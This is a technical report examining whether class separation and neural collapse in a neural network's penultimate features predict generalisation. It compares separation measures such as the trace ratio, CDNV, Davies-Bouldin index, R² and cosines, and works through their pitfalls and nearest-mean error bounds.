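# Whether the separation of classes in a neural network's representations indicates how well it generalises

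## The question and the background it needs

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs into cats, trucks and frogs. The network internally represents each input as a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. After training, the vectors of one class are usually close together and farther from those of other classes. Class separation is the distance between the classes relative to the spread within each. This report examines whether class separation indicates how well a network generalises, meaning how well it performs on data not used in its training.

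Suppose an engineer has several trained networks and their training data, but little or no labelled data left for a test. A number computed from the vectors alone could help the engineer choose between the networks. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, ran a contest on this problem at a large machine-learning conference. Entrants submitted code that took in a trained network with its training set and returned one number, and the organisers checked whether those numbers ranked the networks correctly. They argued that when labelled examples are few, setting some aside just to pick a model is a poor use of them.

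### Features, class means and variance

A deep network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. All the layers except the last together compute a function $h$ that turns an input $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, called the penultimate features, or simply the features. The last layer is linear. For each class $c$, it has a weight vector $w_c$ and a number $b_c$, and it computes the score $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$. The network outputs the class with the highest score. It can therefore tell cats from trucks only if a flat boundary separates their features, which is why researchers look for signs of good learning in the features.

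The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the examples in class $c$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all examples. Within-class variance is the average squared distance from an example's features to its own class mean. Between-class variance is the average squared distance from the class means to the global mean.

Suppose a network gives two images of cats the features (4, 1) and (4, −1), and two images of trucks the features (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The class means are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and the global mean is (0, 0). Every image lies at squared distance 1 from its class mean, and every class mean lies at squared distance 16 from the global mean, so the within-class variance is 1 and the between-class variance is 16. Doubling every coordinate would change these to 4 and 64 but leave the classes just as easy to tell apart, because only the ratio of the variances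 matters. Researchers often keep the full covariance matrices, $\Sigma_W$ within classes and $\Sigma_B$ between them, which record the spread in each direction rather than the total.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two class means. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many networks set all negative features to zero, so the raw cosine between two class means cannot fall below zero, however distinct the classes are. The centred cosine avoids this problem by subtracting the global mean from both class means first.

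### Neural collapse

The most studied form of class separation is an extreme one. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training set. The features drifted towards a rigid pattern, which they named neural collapse. With $K$ classes, it has four parts:

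1. The features of each class shrink to their class mean, so that $\Sigma_W \to 0$. In practice researchers track within-class spread relative to between-class spread, for the reason the cats and trucks illustrate.
2. The centred class means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal length, and the cosine between every pair approaches $-1/(K-1)$. This is the simplex arrangement, or simplex equiangular tight frame.
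3. The classifier's weights line up with the class means. If $W$ has the weight vectors as its rows and $M$ has the centred class means as its columns, then $W^\top/\lVert W\rVert$ and $M/\lVert M\rVert$ converge to each other.
4. The decision becomes "choose the nearest class mean": the class that maximises $\langle w_c, h\rangle + b_c$ is the class that minimises $\lVert h - \mu_c\rVert$.

The value $-1/(K-1)$ comes from the centring. With classes of equal size, the centred means add up to zero. If each has length $r$ and each pair has cosine $a$, the squared length of their sum is $Kr^2 + K(K-1)r^2a$, which is zero only when $a = -1/(K-1)$. This is −1 for two classes, about −0.11 for ten, and about −0.001 for a thousand. With a thousand classes, a centred cosine near zero can therefore correspond to the largest angle that all pairs can have at once. For centred means of equal length, the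 average cosine is $-1/(K-1)$ whether or not the network has collapsed, and collapse removes the variation around that average.

Papyan and colleagues proved that once each class's features have shrunk to their mean and the class means form a simplex arrangement, an optimal final layer must line up with those means and assign each input to the class with the nearest one. Optimal here means having either the least squared error or the widest margin.

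Collapse is a limit, and real networks approach it to varying degrees. Kothapalli (2022), in the review *Neural Collapse*, notes that no agreed threshold separates a collapsed network from an uncollapsed one, and attributes some of the field's contradictory results to this. *Flat oceans* (2026) found that the strength of the concentration depends on the layer and on the activation function, the simple nonlinear operation between layers. Fitting the training data does not guarantee collapse either. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, describes one setup in which a network reached 100% training accuracy by the tenth pass through the data. After 600 passes with cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, its ratio of within-class to between-class variance was still above 0.076. The study's criterion for collapse was 0.01 for most of its networks.

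### Perfect training scores, unequal test scores

A proxy for test performance would have little use if training accuracy already did the job. It does not, because modern networks can fit almost anything. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also trained networks on copies of the data in which random labels replaced the true ones. All the networks in this table reached 100% accuracy on their training labels:

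| Network | Training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception, with randomly cropped images | true | 89.31% |
| Inception | true | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | true | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | true | 52.39% |
| Inception | random | 9.78% |

The last row is chance level for ten classes. The Inception network here has about 1.65 million adjustable parameters and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so many parameter settings fit every training label but can give different predictions on other images. The network's design, the optimisation method, the learning rate and other factors affect which of these settings training reaches. Jiang and colleagues saw differences of up to 20% in test accuracy between networks that had the same architecture, the same regularisation and 100% training accuracy.

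### Which performance, and separation on which data

"Generalisation" covers at least four different targets, and a measure that predicts one may fail on another.

Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on new examples from the same source as the training data. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, the two measures give the same ranking, since the gap equals the test error. Otherwise the rankings can differ. A network with 60% training accuracy and 58% test accuracy has a gap of 2 points, while one with 100% and 90% has a gap of 10 points but is far more accurate on new examples. Some definitions of good generalisation avoid this problem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), for instance, counts a small gap as good generalisation only where training error is also low.

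Transfer means using the features to classify a different set of classes, often after training a new final layer on a few examples of each. For example, features learned for telling animals from vehicles might be used to tell cats from dogs. Very tight classes could plausibly hurt transfer, because the differences between cats and dogs are within-class variation in the original task. Under distribution shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs change, as when a driving system trained in one city is used in another with different roads and weather.

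Separation can be measured on the examples that trained the network (training separation) or on labelled examples kept out of training (held-out separation). Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, attribute much of the confusion about neural collapse to papers that don't specify which they mean. Training separation needs no extra labels, so if it reliably tracked test accuracy, an engineer would learn something new from it. Held-out separation requires labelled new examples, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy on them directly. A correlation between held-out separation and accuracy is also almost inevitable, because features that scatter widely around their class means on new data will produce erratic decisions on that data, a point Hui and colleagues make about their own results. Held-out separation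 is more interesting as a predictor of performance on new classes or changed inputs.

### Scoring a proxy

To test a proxy, researchers train many networks, compute the measure on each, and compare the values with the networks' performance. A common way to compare them is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. It is the number of pairs of networks that the measure and performance rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones, and a measure unrelated to performance scores about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the measure ranks the better network higher in three pairs out of four. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) recommends τ partly because it translates directly into model selection. If separation helps,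 it should correlate positively with test accuracy and negatively with the gap. Both signs flip for measures on which lower values mean more separation.

For comparison, *Flatness After All?* (2025) reports a τ of 0.84 between the generalisation gap and a measure of how sharply the training loss curves around the final parameters. That measure uses only training data, so the training set can contain information about the gap, whether or not class separation does.

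A measure can correlate highly with a network's performance without any direct link between them, because a hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as depth or learning rate) may affect both. For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 networks while varying seven hyperparameters. They imagined a measure that depends on a network's depth and is otherwise random. It would reach a τ of 0.362 across their networks, but only 0.11 when they compared networks that differed in a single hyperparameter and averaged over all seven. Any study that pools deep and shallow networks, or long and short training runs, is open to this objection.

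The other common yardstick is the R² of a linear fit, which is the share of the variation in performance between networks that the best straight line from the measure accounts for. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses an adjusted version of it alongside Kendall's τ. One measure of class separation is also called R². It compares cosine distances within classes to cosine distances overall in a single network, whereas the R² of a fit describes a collection of networks. A network could have a separation R² of 0.9 in a study where the linear fit from that index to accuracy has an R² of 0.1.

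### Two expectations

Many researchers expect separation to reflect good learning, because a network that has found what cats have in common should map all cats, including new ones, to nearly the same place. Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy improve in most of their networks as neural collapse proceeded, and listed better generalisation among its benefits. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as a structure that can improve generalisation. However, for each combination of dataset and architecture, Papyan and colleagues swept over learning rates and picked the network with the lowest final test error, so their sample is unlikely to contain networks that collapse and generalise badly. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) reported that nobody had yet rigorously explained the late improvement in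 test accuracy.

Others regard separation as a by-product of fitting the training set. Hui and colleagues call neural collapse "primarily an optimization phenomenon". The strongest argument for this view comes from an experiment with random labels in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021). Zhu, Ding and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, and sufficiently large networks still showed neural collapse, although there was nothing to learn. When they trained networks on the true labels with three optimisation methods, all three produced collapse, but test accuracy differed notably. Their explanation is that infinitely many networks can produce the same features on the training set and different features on other data.

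This rules out the simplest optimistic view, that any collapsed network generalises. The *degree* of separation might still carry information, particularly among networks trained on true labels. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, accept that the presence of collapse cannot show whether a network generalises, and look at earlier layers instead. They found that the more random labels a dataset contains, the deeper the layer at which the nearest class mean first classifies the training examples correctly. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) compared the margins of two convolutional networks, one trained on true labels and one on random labels. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The margins were larger throughout with true labels. This comparison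 covers a single pair of networks with an extreme difference in labels, so it does not show whether margins can rank two sensible networks that both learned from correct labels.

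## How class separation is measured

Studies of class separation use at least six measures, and two of these can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders. To compare them, suppose a network gives two images of class A the features (10, 1.2) and (10, 0.8), and two images of class B the features (10, −1.2) and (10, −0.8). The class means are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the global mean is (10, 0). Each point is 0.2 from its class mean, and the class means are 2 apart, so a horizontal boundary halfway between them easily separates the classes.

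### Ratios of spread to distance

To track the shrinking of classes during training, Papyan and colleagues used the trace ratio:

$$\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The pseudo-inverse $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ acts as an inverse in the directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all others. An ordinary inverse usually doesn't exist, because $K$ class means can differ in at most $K-1$ directions and most networks have more features than that. The formula divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance along each principal direction in which the class means differ, then adds up the results and divides by the number of classes. In the example, the class means differ only in the vertical direction, where the within-class variance is 0.04 and the between-class variance is 1.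 With two classes, the trace ratio is 0.04/2 = 0.02.

Many papers call this quantity NC1, after the first part of neural collapse, but the name also refers to other formulas. Rupa uses $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, the total within-class variance divided by the total between-class variance, which is 0.04 here. A threshold for one version therefore does not apply to the other.

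Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, compare classes two at a time. Their class-distance normalised variance, or CDNV, for classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$V_{ij}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_i+\operatorname{Var}_j}{2\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_i$ is the within-class variance of class $i$ alone. The example gives (0.04 + 0.04)/(2 × 4) = 0.01. For more than two classes, researchers average over all pairs. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) contrasts this pairwise approach with more global measures of clustering. In the experiments of Galanti and colleagues, the average CDNV and a trace ratio without the division by $K$ behaved in much the same way.

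The Davies-Bouldin index is an older score for judging clusters. Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, brought it into the winning entry of the NeurIPS 2020 competition. If $S_i$ is the scatter of class $i$, here the square root of its variance, the index is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{S_i+S_j}{\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert}.$$

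The example gives (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. For two classes with equal variance, the index is twice the square root of the CDNV, so the two measures rank networks identically. With more classes the rankings can differ, because the maximum includes only the least separated neighbour of each class. Natekar and Sharma found that replacing the maximum with the mean over the other classes worked better on most of their tasks.

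The separation index $R^2$ comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, who built it from cosine distance, meaning one minus the cosine similarity of two examples' features:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between examples of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average distance between any two examples. Both averages give every class equal weight and include each example paired with itself. In the four-point example, $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is about 0.0004 and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ about 0.0103, so $R^2$ is about 0.96. Kornblith and colleagues show that when classes are of equal size and every feature vector is scaled to length 1, $R^2$ is the share of total variance that lies between classes. The ratio of within-class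 to between-class variance is then $1/R^2-1$.

The table also includes the two cosines between class means. "Shifting" means adding the same vector to all features, and "rescaling" means multiplying all of them by the same positive number.

| Measure | Range | More separated | Unchanged by | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ratio | 0 upwards | lower | shifting, rotating, rescaling | 0.02 |
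| CDNV | 0 upwards | lower | shifting, rotating, rescaling | 0.01 |
| Davies-Bouldin index | 0 upwards | lower | shifting, rotating, rescaling | 0.2 |
| Separation index $R^2$ | 0 to 1 | higher | rotating, rescaling, changing the length of any one feature vector | 0.96 |
| Raw cosine | −1 to 1 | lower | rotating, rescaling | 0.98 |
| Centred cosine | −1 to 1 | lower, for a single pair | shifting, rotating, rescaling | −1 |

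### Where the ratios disagree

The four ratios agree about the example because its classes spread only in the direction that separates them. If the classes also spread sideways, so that A has the points (15, 1.2) and (5, 0.8) and B has (15, −1.2) and (5, −0.8), the class means don't move and the same horizontal boundary still separates the classes. The trace ratio stays at 0.02, because spread in directions where the class means coincide doesn't affect it. The CDNV, however, rises from 0.01 to 6.26, and the Davies-Bouldin index rises from 0.2 to about 5. Low values of either measure mean compact classes, but high values don't prove that a linear classifier will perform poorly.

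Two measures of separation can also rank trained networks in opposite orders. Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used nine loss functions and regularisers, and measured separation on the training images. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly removes features during training, had an $R^2$ of 0.461, compared with 0.420 for label smoothing, which softens the target labels. The higher $R^2$ indicates that the dropout networks were better separated, but their trace ratio of 9.7, compared with 9.0 for label smoothing, indicates that they were less well separated.

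The two measures also give values of different sizes. With ordinary cross-entropy, $R^2$ was 0.349, so the within-class variance of the length-1 features was about 1.9 times the between-class variance. The trace ratio for the same networks was 21.2. The trace ratio adds up a separate ratio for each direction, so it can be much larger than a ratio of totals if the class means barely differ in some directions.

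Whether classes count as collapsed can depend on the measure used, because the trace ratio can fall while another reasonable measure of within-class variability rises. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) trained networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets and measured their features on the training data. At the last hidden layer, the trace ratio fell by two to three orders of magnitude, while the study's own ratio for within-class variability rose from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72.

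### Raw cosine between class means

The raw cosine in the example is (10 × 10 − 1 × 1)/(10² + 1²) = 99/101, or 0.98, which makes the vectors look nearly identical. It is this high because the first coordinate is 10 for every point and so carries no information about class. If that coordinate were 100, the raw cosine would be 0.9998, but the distances between the points would be the same. Subtracting the global mean removes this shared offset. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) centres its vectors when it compares the average representations of frequent tokens in language models, because the offset would otherwise dominate every similarity.

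Class centres can have high cosine similarity even when a linear classifier distinguishes the classes well above chance. In *Self-Supervised Learning Strategies for a Platform to Test the Toxicity*, Lautenschlager, Friederich and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on images of zebrafish embryos, most of them exposed to chemicals that disturb development. They used SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. They then averaged the features of the training images in each of the dataset's ten classes to find the class centres. The lowest raw cosine between any two centres was 0.86. Yet a linear classifier trained on the same features reached 79.9% accuracy on test images, compared with an average of 10% for uniform random guessing. A network trained with labels in the original study of the dataset had reached 89%.

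Individual images were less alike than the class centres, with an average cosine of 0.64, because averaging cancels much of what is particular to each image and keeps what all the images share. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of their mean, so the mean vector, which represents the shared part, has length 0.8. Lautenschlager and colleagues concluded that the features occupied only a small part of the available sphere. They did not report centred cosines, which would have shown how the classes differ within that part.

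The separation index also uses cosines but is much less affected by an offset. In the four-point example, all the cosine distances are tiny, but $R^2$ depends only on the ratio of the distances within classes to the distances overall, and that ratio is also tiny. When Kornblith and colleagues subtracted the mean activations before computing $R^2$, the values for the nine losses changed by at most 0.01 and their ranking stayed the same.

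A second problem, which centring does not remove, is that a network can often rescale individual features without changing its output. Suppose the network in the example divides the first feature by 100 and multiplies the matching weights in the final layer by 100. Every class score stays the same, but the class means become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and the raw cosine between them falls from 0.98 to −0.98. Rescaling can also change ratios. In the stretched version of the example, the same change lowers the CDNV from 6.26 to about 0.01.

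Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed cosine similarity in linear models of the kind that recommend products. Such a model learns one vector per user and one per item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from their dot product. If training penalises only the size of the predictions, any rescaling of the dimensions gives an equally good solution. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero. Penalising the user and item vectors separately, as weight decay does in deep networks, removes this freedom and makes the cosines unique. Their values still depend on the penalty, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best guide to similarity. They proved their results only for linear models, but expect deep networks to have similar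 or worse problems because different layers often have different penalties.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) responds that the problem comes from training with dot products but evaluating with cosines. If a model normalises its vectors to length 1 during training, the rescaling freedom disappears, and cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance. This is correct, but a standard classifier computes its scores from unnormalised dot products, so the warning still applies to most networks in this field.

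### Centred cosine

The centred cosine has a limitation of its own, which comes from the centring. With balanced classes and centred means of equal length, its average over all pairs is fixed at $-1/(K-1)$, even for an untrained network. Here are three arrangements of four classes, all with centred means of length 1:

| Arrangement of the four centred means | Cosines of the six pairs | Average | Standard deviation |
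|---|---|---|---|
| Corners of a regular tetrahedron | six of −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Two perpendicular lines, with a class at each end | two of −1, four of 0 | −1/3 | 0.47 |
| Two classes at one point, two at the opposite point | two of 1, four of −1 | −1/3 | 0.94 |

In the last arrangement, no classifier that uses only the class means could tell a class from its twin, yet the average cosine is the same as in the perfect simplex arrangement. With two classes there is only one cosine, so there is no spread to examine. That cosine is −1 unless the class means coincide, because the global mean lies on the line between them and the centred means therefore point in opposite directions. The four-point example would still give −1 if its classes were very close together.

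Studies of neural collapse therefore report the spread of the cosines. Papyan and colleagues plotted the standard deviation of the centred cosines over all pairs and their average absolute deviation from $-1/(K-1)$. Rupa also uses the second measure. Taking absolute values prevents deviations in opposite directions from cancelling out. The lengths of the centred means need a separate check, since the identity for the average cosine holds only when the lengths are equal. In the ImageNet networks of Kornblith and colleagues, the standard deviation of these lengths was 13% of their average with cross-entropy and 45% with squared error.

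The spread of the cosines between class means should be compared with the spread for random directions. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and their cosines have a standard deviation of about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, or 0.022 for ResNet-50's 2,048 features. An even arrangement therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. Kornblith and colleagues measured 0.119 with cross-entropy and 0.011 with squared error, so the class means of the network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, were less evenly arranged than random directions would be. The likely reason is that the network places related classes, such as two breeds of dog, near each other, so an uneven arrangement may reflect real similarities between classes. The spread of the cosines also doesn't measure how far each class scatters around its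 mean, so it can't replace the ratios.

### Cosine between class weight vectors

The cosine between two classes' weight vectors in the final layer requires no data at all:

$$\cos(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\langle w_i,w_j\rangle}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

After full neural collapse, the weight vectors are proportional to the centred class means, so the cosines between the weight vectors equal those between the centred means. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) therefore tracks the spread of the weight cosines as a practical substitute for measuring how the means are arranged.

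In networks that have not reached neural collapse, the classifier weights can be a poor substitute for the class means. Kornblith and colleagues stopped training at the best held-out accuracy and compared the weights with the centred training means, after scaling each matrix to length 1. With cross-entropy, the squared distance between the matrices was 0.92, where 0 means perfect alignment and 2 means they are perpendicular. Dropout lowered the spread of the cosines between class means from 0.119 to 0.085, which indicates that the classes became more evenly arranged. But it raised the spread of the weight cosines from 0.034 to 0.061, so measuring only the weights would have led to the opposite conclusion.

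Adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weight vector changes the cosines between the weight vectors but not the predictions, because every class score changes by the same amount, $\langle v,h\rangle$. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026) removes this shared offset by subtracting the mean weight vector before computing the cosines. Rescaling individual features can still change the cosines. Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the data, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) does for linear probes, fixes this.

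Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, examined what weight cosines correspond to. They put the cosines of all pairs of classes into a class similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per class. They built a second matrix from how often the network mistakes each class for each other class, and a third from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, in which two breeds of dog are closer than a dog and a wok. They compared the three matrices throughout the training of six networks on a subset of ImageNet.

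Most of the resemblance between the weight cosines and the WordNet similarities developed within the first 25 passes through the data, while accuracy kept improving markedly until somewhere between pass 50 and pass 100. When the networks made mistakes, they mostly chose a class whose weight vector was similar to that of the correct class. However, four networks with almost the same test accuracy differed in how closely their weight cosines matched WordNet and their own confusions. Weight cosines thus help to predict which classes a network will confuse, but these results give little reason to think that they show how often it will confuse them.

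### Choices that change a score

Two researchers who apply the same formula to the same network can get different numbers if they measure different layers. Galanti and colleagues found a lower CDNV in a residual network's penultimate features than in those of the embedding layer before it, on training images, test images and new classes. Natekar and Sharma often preferred earlier layers because they suspected that the penultimate layer may look consistent whether or not a network generalises. Their choice of layer affected how well the index predicted the generalisation gap. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports the average CDNV at every layer instead of choosing one. Researchers must also decide how to handle convolutional layers, which output a grid of numbers for each image. Kornblith and colleagues flattened the grid into one long vector, while Natekar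 and Sharma tried two ways of compressing it, so the resulting scores aren't directly comparable.

Small samples make classes look better separated than they are. Suppose two classes have the same distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$, and a researcher measures $n$ examples of each. The two sample means differ by chance, with an expected squared distance of $2\sigma^2/n$. The measured variance averages $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$, because each sample mean is closer to its own examples than the true mean is. The CDNV is then roughly $(n-1)/2$, which is 2 for five examples per class and about 250 for 500, although the classes are equally inseparable in both cases. $R^2$ has the same bias, and with one example per class it equals 1 for any network whose features don't all point the same way. Natekar and Sharma averaged their index over small batches of data, so they had to choose batches large enough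 to hold a reasonable number of examples of each class.

*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) reduces this bias by leaving out the example under test when computing the class means used to classify it. In the four-point example, leaving a point out doubles its distance to its class mean, from 0.2 to 0.4.

Linear separability also depends on the number of features. If there are at least as many features as examples, a linear boundary can almost always separate the examples under any labelling, even a random one. Perfect linear separation of 1,000 examples with 2,048 features is therefore no evidence that the network has found anything that examples of the same class have in common.

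The number of classes affects how far apart they can be. A simplex arrangement of $K$ classes needs at least $K-1$ dimensions, but some face-recognition systems have millions of classes and only 512 features. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) studies such cases and derives bounds on how far each class can lie from the rest, given the number of classes and dimensions. When the feature dimension of ResNet-50 was reduced on ImageNet, the best achievable distance and test accuracy both fell slowly, along similar curves. A low separation score may therefore result from having too few dimensions for the task. Averages are also harder to interpret when there are many classes. A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, so if most of a network's errors come from a few hundred pairs of very similar classes, an average over all pairs can hide them.

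Normalisation can also change a score. For the label-smoothing networks, $R^2$ was 0.420 with cosine distance and 0.366 with Euclidean distance, although the nine losses ranked in the same order with both. In the four-point example, subtracting the global mean before computing $R^2$ raises it from 0.96 to exactly 1. This is because centring makes all points of a class lie in the same direction, and cosine distance ignores their remaining difference in length (1.2 versus 0.8).

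When classes are imbalanced, the global mean depends on how the classes are weighted. The study of test-case prioritisation averages the class means with equal weight. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) averages over all examples, so the global mean shifts towards the large classes and the centred means no longer add up to zero. If three class means lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, equal weights make every centred cosine −0.5. If one class has 98% of the examples and the others 1% each, weighting by examples puts the global mean very close to the large class's mean, and the centred cosine between the two small classes becomes about +0.48. The 2023 paper also weights the within-class covariance by examples, so the spread of the large classes dominates its trace ratio. $R^2$ gives each class equal weight, so a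 rare class with a wide scatter lowers it as much as a common one would.

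## What theory says about separation and error

The simplest classifier that uses class means assigns each input to the class whose mean is nearest. After full neural collapse, a network's final layer applies the same rule. A short algebraic argument relates this classifier's error to class separation. Relating separation on the training set to error on new data is much harder, and every theorem that does so requires an additional assumption about the data or the network.

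### The nearest-mean error bound

Take two classes, A and B, whose feature means lie a distance $d$ apart, and let $u$ be the vector of length 1 that points from A's mean towards B's. A new input from class A has the features $\mu_A+e$, where $e$ is its deviation from the class mean. Its squared distance to its own mean is $\lVert e\rVert^2$, and its squared distance to B's mean is

$$\lVert e-d\,u\rVert^2=\lVert e\rVert^2-2d\langle e,u\rangle+d^2.$$

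The classifier makes a mistake when the second distance is smaller. This happens when $\langle e,u\rangle>d/2$, meaning that the input is more than halfway towards B along the line joining the means. Deviations at a right angle to that line add the same amount to both squared distances, so they do not affect which is smaller.

Write $X$ for the deviation along the line. Its average is zero, and its variance is $v$. For any positive numbers $t$ and $s$,

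$$P(X\ge t)\;\le\;P\big((X+s)^2\ge(t+s)^2\big)\;\le\;\frac{v+s^2}{(t+s)^2}.$$

The second step uses Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and has average $a$ reaches a level $b$ with probability at most $a/b$. The right-hand side is smallest at $s=v/t$, where it equals $v/(v+t^2)$. This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality. Setting $t=d/2$ gives

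$$P(\text{error on class A})\;\le\;\frac{v}{v+d^2/4}.$$

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that the variance alone can't give a tighter bound, because some distributions reach this one. With $d=2$ and $v=0.25$, the bound is 20%. If ties count as errors, a class reaches it when 20% of its points lie halfway to the other mean and 80% lie 0.25 from their own mean, on the side away from the other class. Real features usually have a lower error than this. A Gaussian class with the same $d$ and $v$ has an error of 2.3%.

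For the inequality to limit the error on new inputs, the means, $d$ and $v$ must all describe the population, meaning the full distribution from which those inputs come. If they describe the training examples instead, the inequality is still true, but it limits only the error on those examples. After collapse, the training value of $v$ is zero, so the bound is zero too, which shows only that the network classifies its training set correctly. Its accuracy on new inputs can still be no better than chance.

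A collapsed network compares new inputs with the *training* means, which may differ from the means of new examples. Suppose new examples of class A centre on a point shifted towards B by a distance $b$, with $b$ less than $d/2$. The bound then becomes $v/(v+(d/2-b)^2)$, where $d$ is now the distance between the training means. With $d=2$ and $v=0.04$, a shift of 0.5 raises the bound from 3.8% to 13.8%. A researcher cannot detect this shift from the training features, but can estimate it from labelled held-out examples.

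### Equal CDNV, unequal error

The CDNV uses the total variance of each class, which is at least as large as the variance along the joining line. Replacing $v$ with the total variance therefore keeps the bound valid, and for two equally common classes the average error is at most four times the CDNV. However, harmless sideways spread also raises the CDNV, as it did in the stretched four-point example.

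Suppose two Gaussian classes have means at distance 1 and each has a total variance of 0.25, giving a CDNV of 0.25. If all the variance lies along the line joining the means, the standard deviation along that line is 0.5. The halfway point is then one standard deviation from each mean, so the error is about 16%. If the variance is spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the variance along the line is only 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The halfway point is ten standard deviations from each mean, so the error is less than one in $10^{23}$. The CDNV is the same in both cases, but the bound that uses $v$ is 50% in the first and 1% in the second, far above the true error in both.

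Galanti and colleagues proved a version of this for a classifier that estimates each class mean from $n$ examples. With $K$ classes, the expected error is at most $16(K-1)V(1+1/n)$, where $V$ is the CDNV. If each class spreads equally in all $p$ feature dimensions, the factor $1+1/n$ drops to $1/p+1/n$, and for Gaussian classes the error is exponentially small in $p/V$. Two networks with the same CDNV can therefore have very different error bounds, depending on the shape of their classes.

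*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) defined the directional CDNV, $v/d^2$, which counts only the variance along the line between the class means, and used it to explain how error can be low when the ordinary CDNV is large. This situation arises in practice. Luthra and colleagues trained networks on a subset of ImageNet with four self-supervised methods, which use no labels, for 1,000 passes through the data. The directional CDNV fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.13, while the ordinary CDNV fell only modestly and in some cases rose for a while.

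Variance away from the line between the class means does matter when we estimate those means from only a few examples. Each estimate then has a random error that depends on the total variance, and these errors tilt the boundary between the classes. In the bound of Luthra and colleagues, the terms for this effect shrink as the number of examples per class grows, leaving only the directional CDNV. Most networks train on hundreds or thousands of examples per class, so the effect mainly matters for few-shot learning.

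### From the training set to new data

Most theory about neural collapse doesn't cover new data, because it leaves out the network's inputs. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) introduced the unconstrained features model, which much of this work uses. This model treats the feature vector of every training example as a free parameter and optimises these vectors together with the final layer. The justification, as Kothapalli explains it, is that a sufficiently expressive network can place its training features wherever the loss is lowest. Collapsed arrangements minimise the loss in this model, which helps to explain why collapse is so common. But the model gives no feature vector for a new image, so it has, in the words of the 2020 paper, "no hope of generalizing to a test set".

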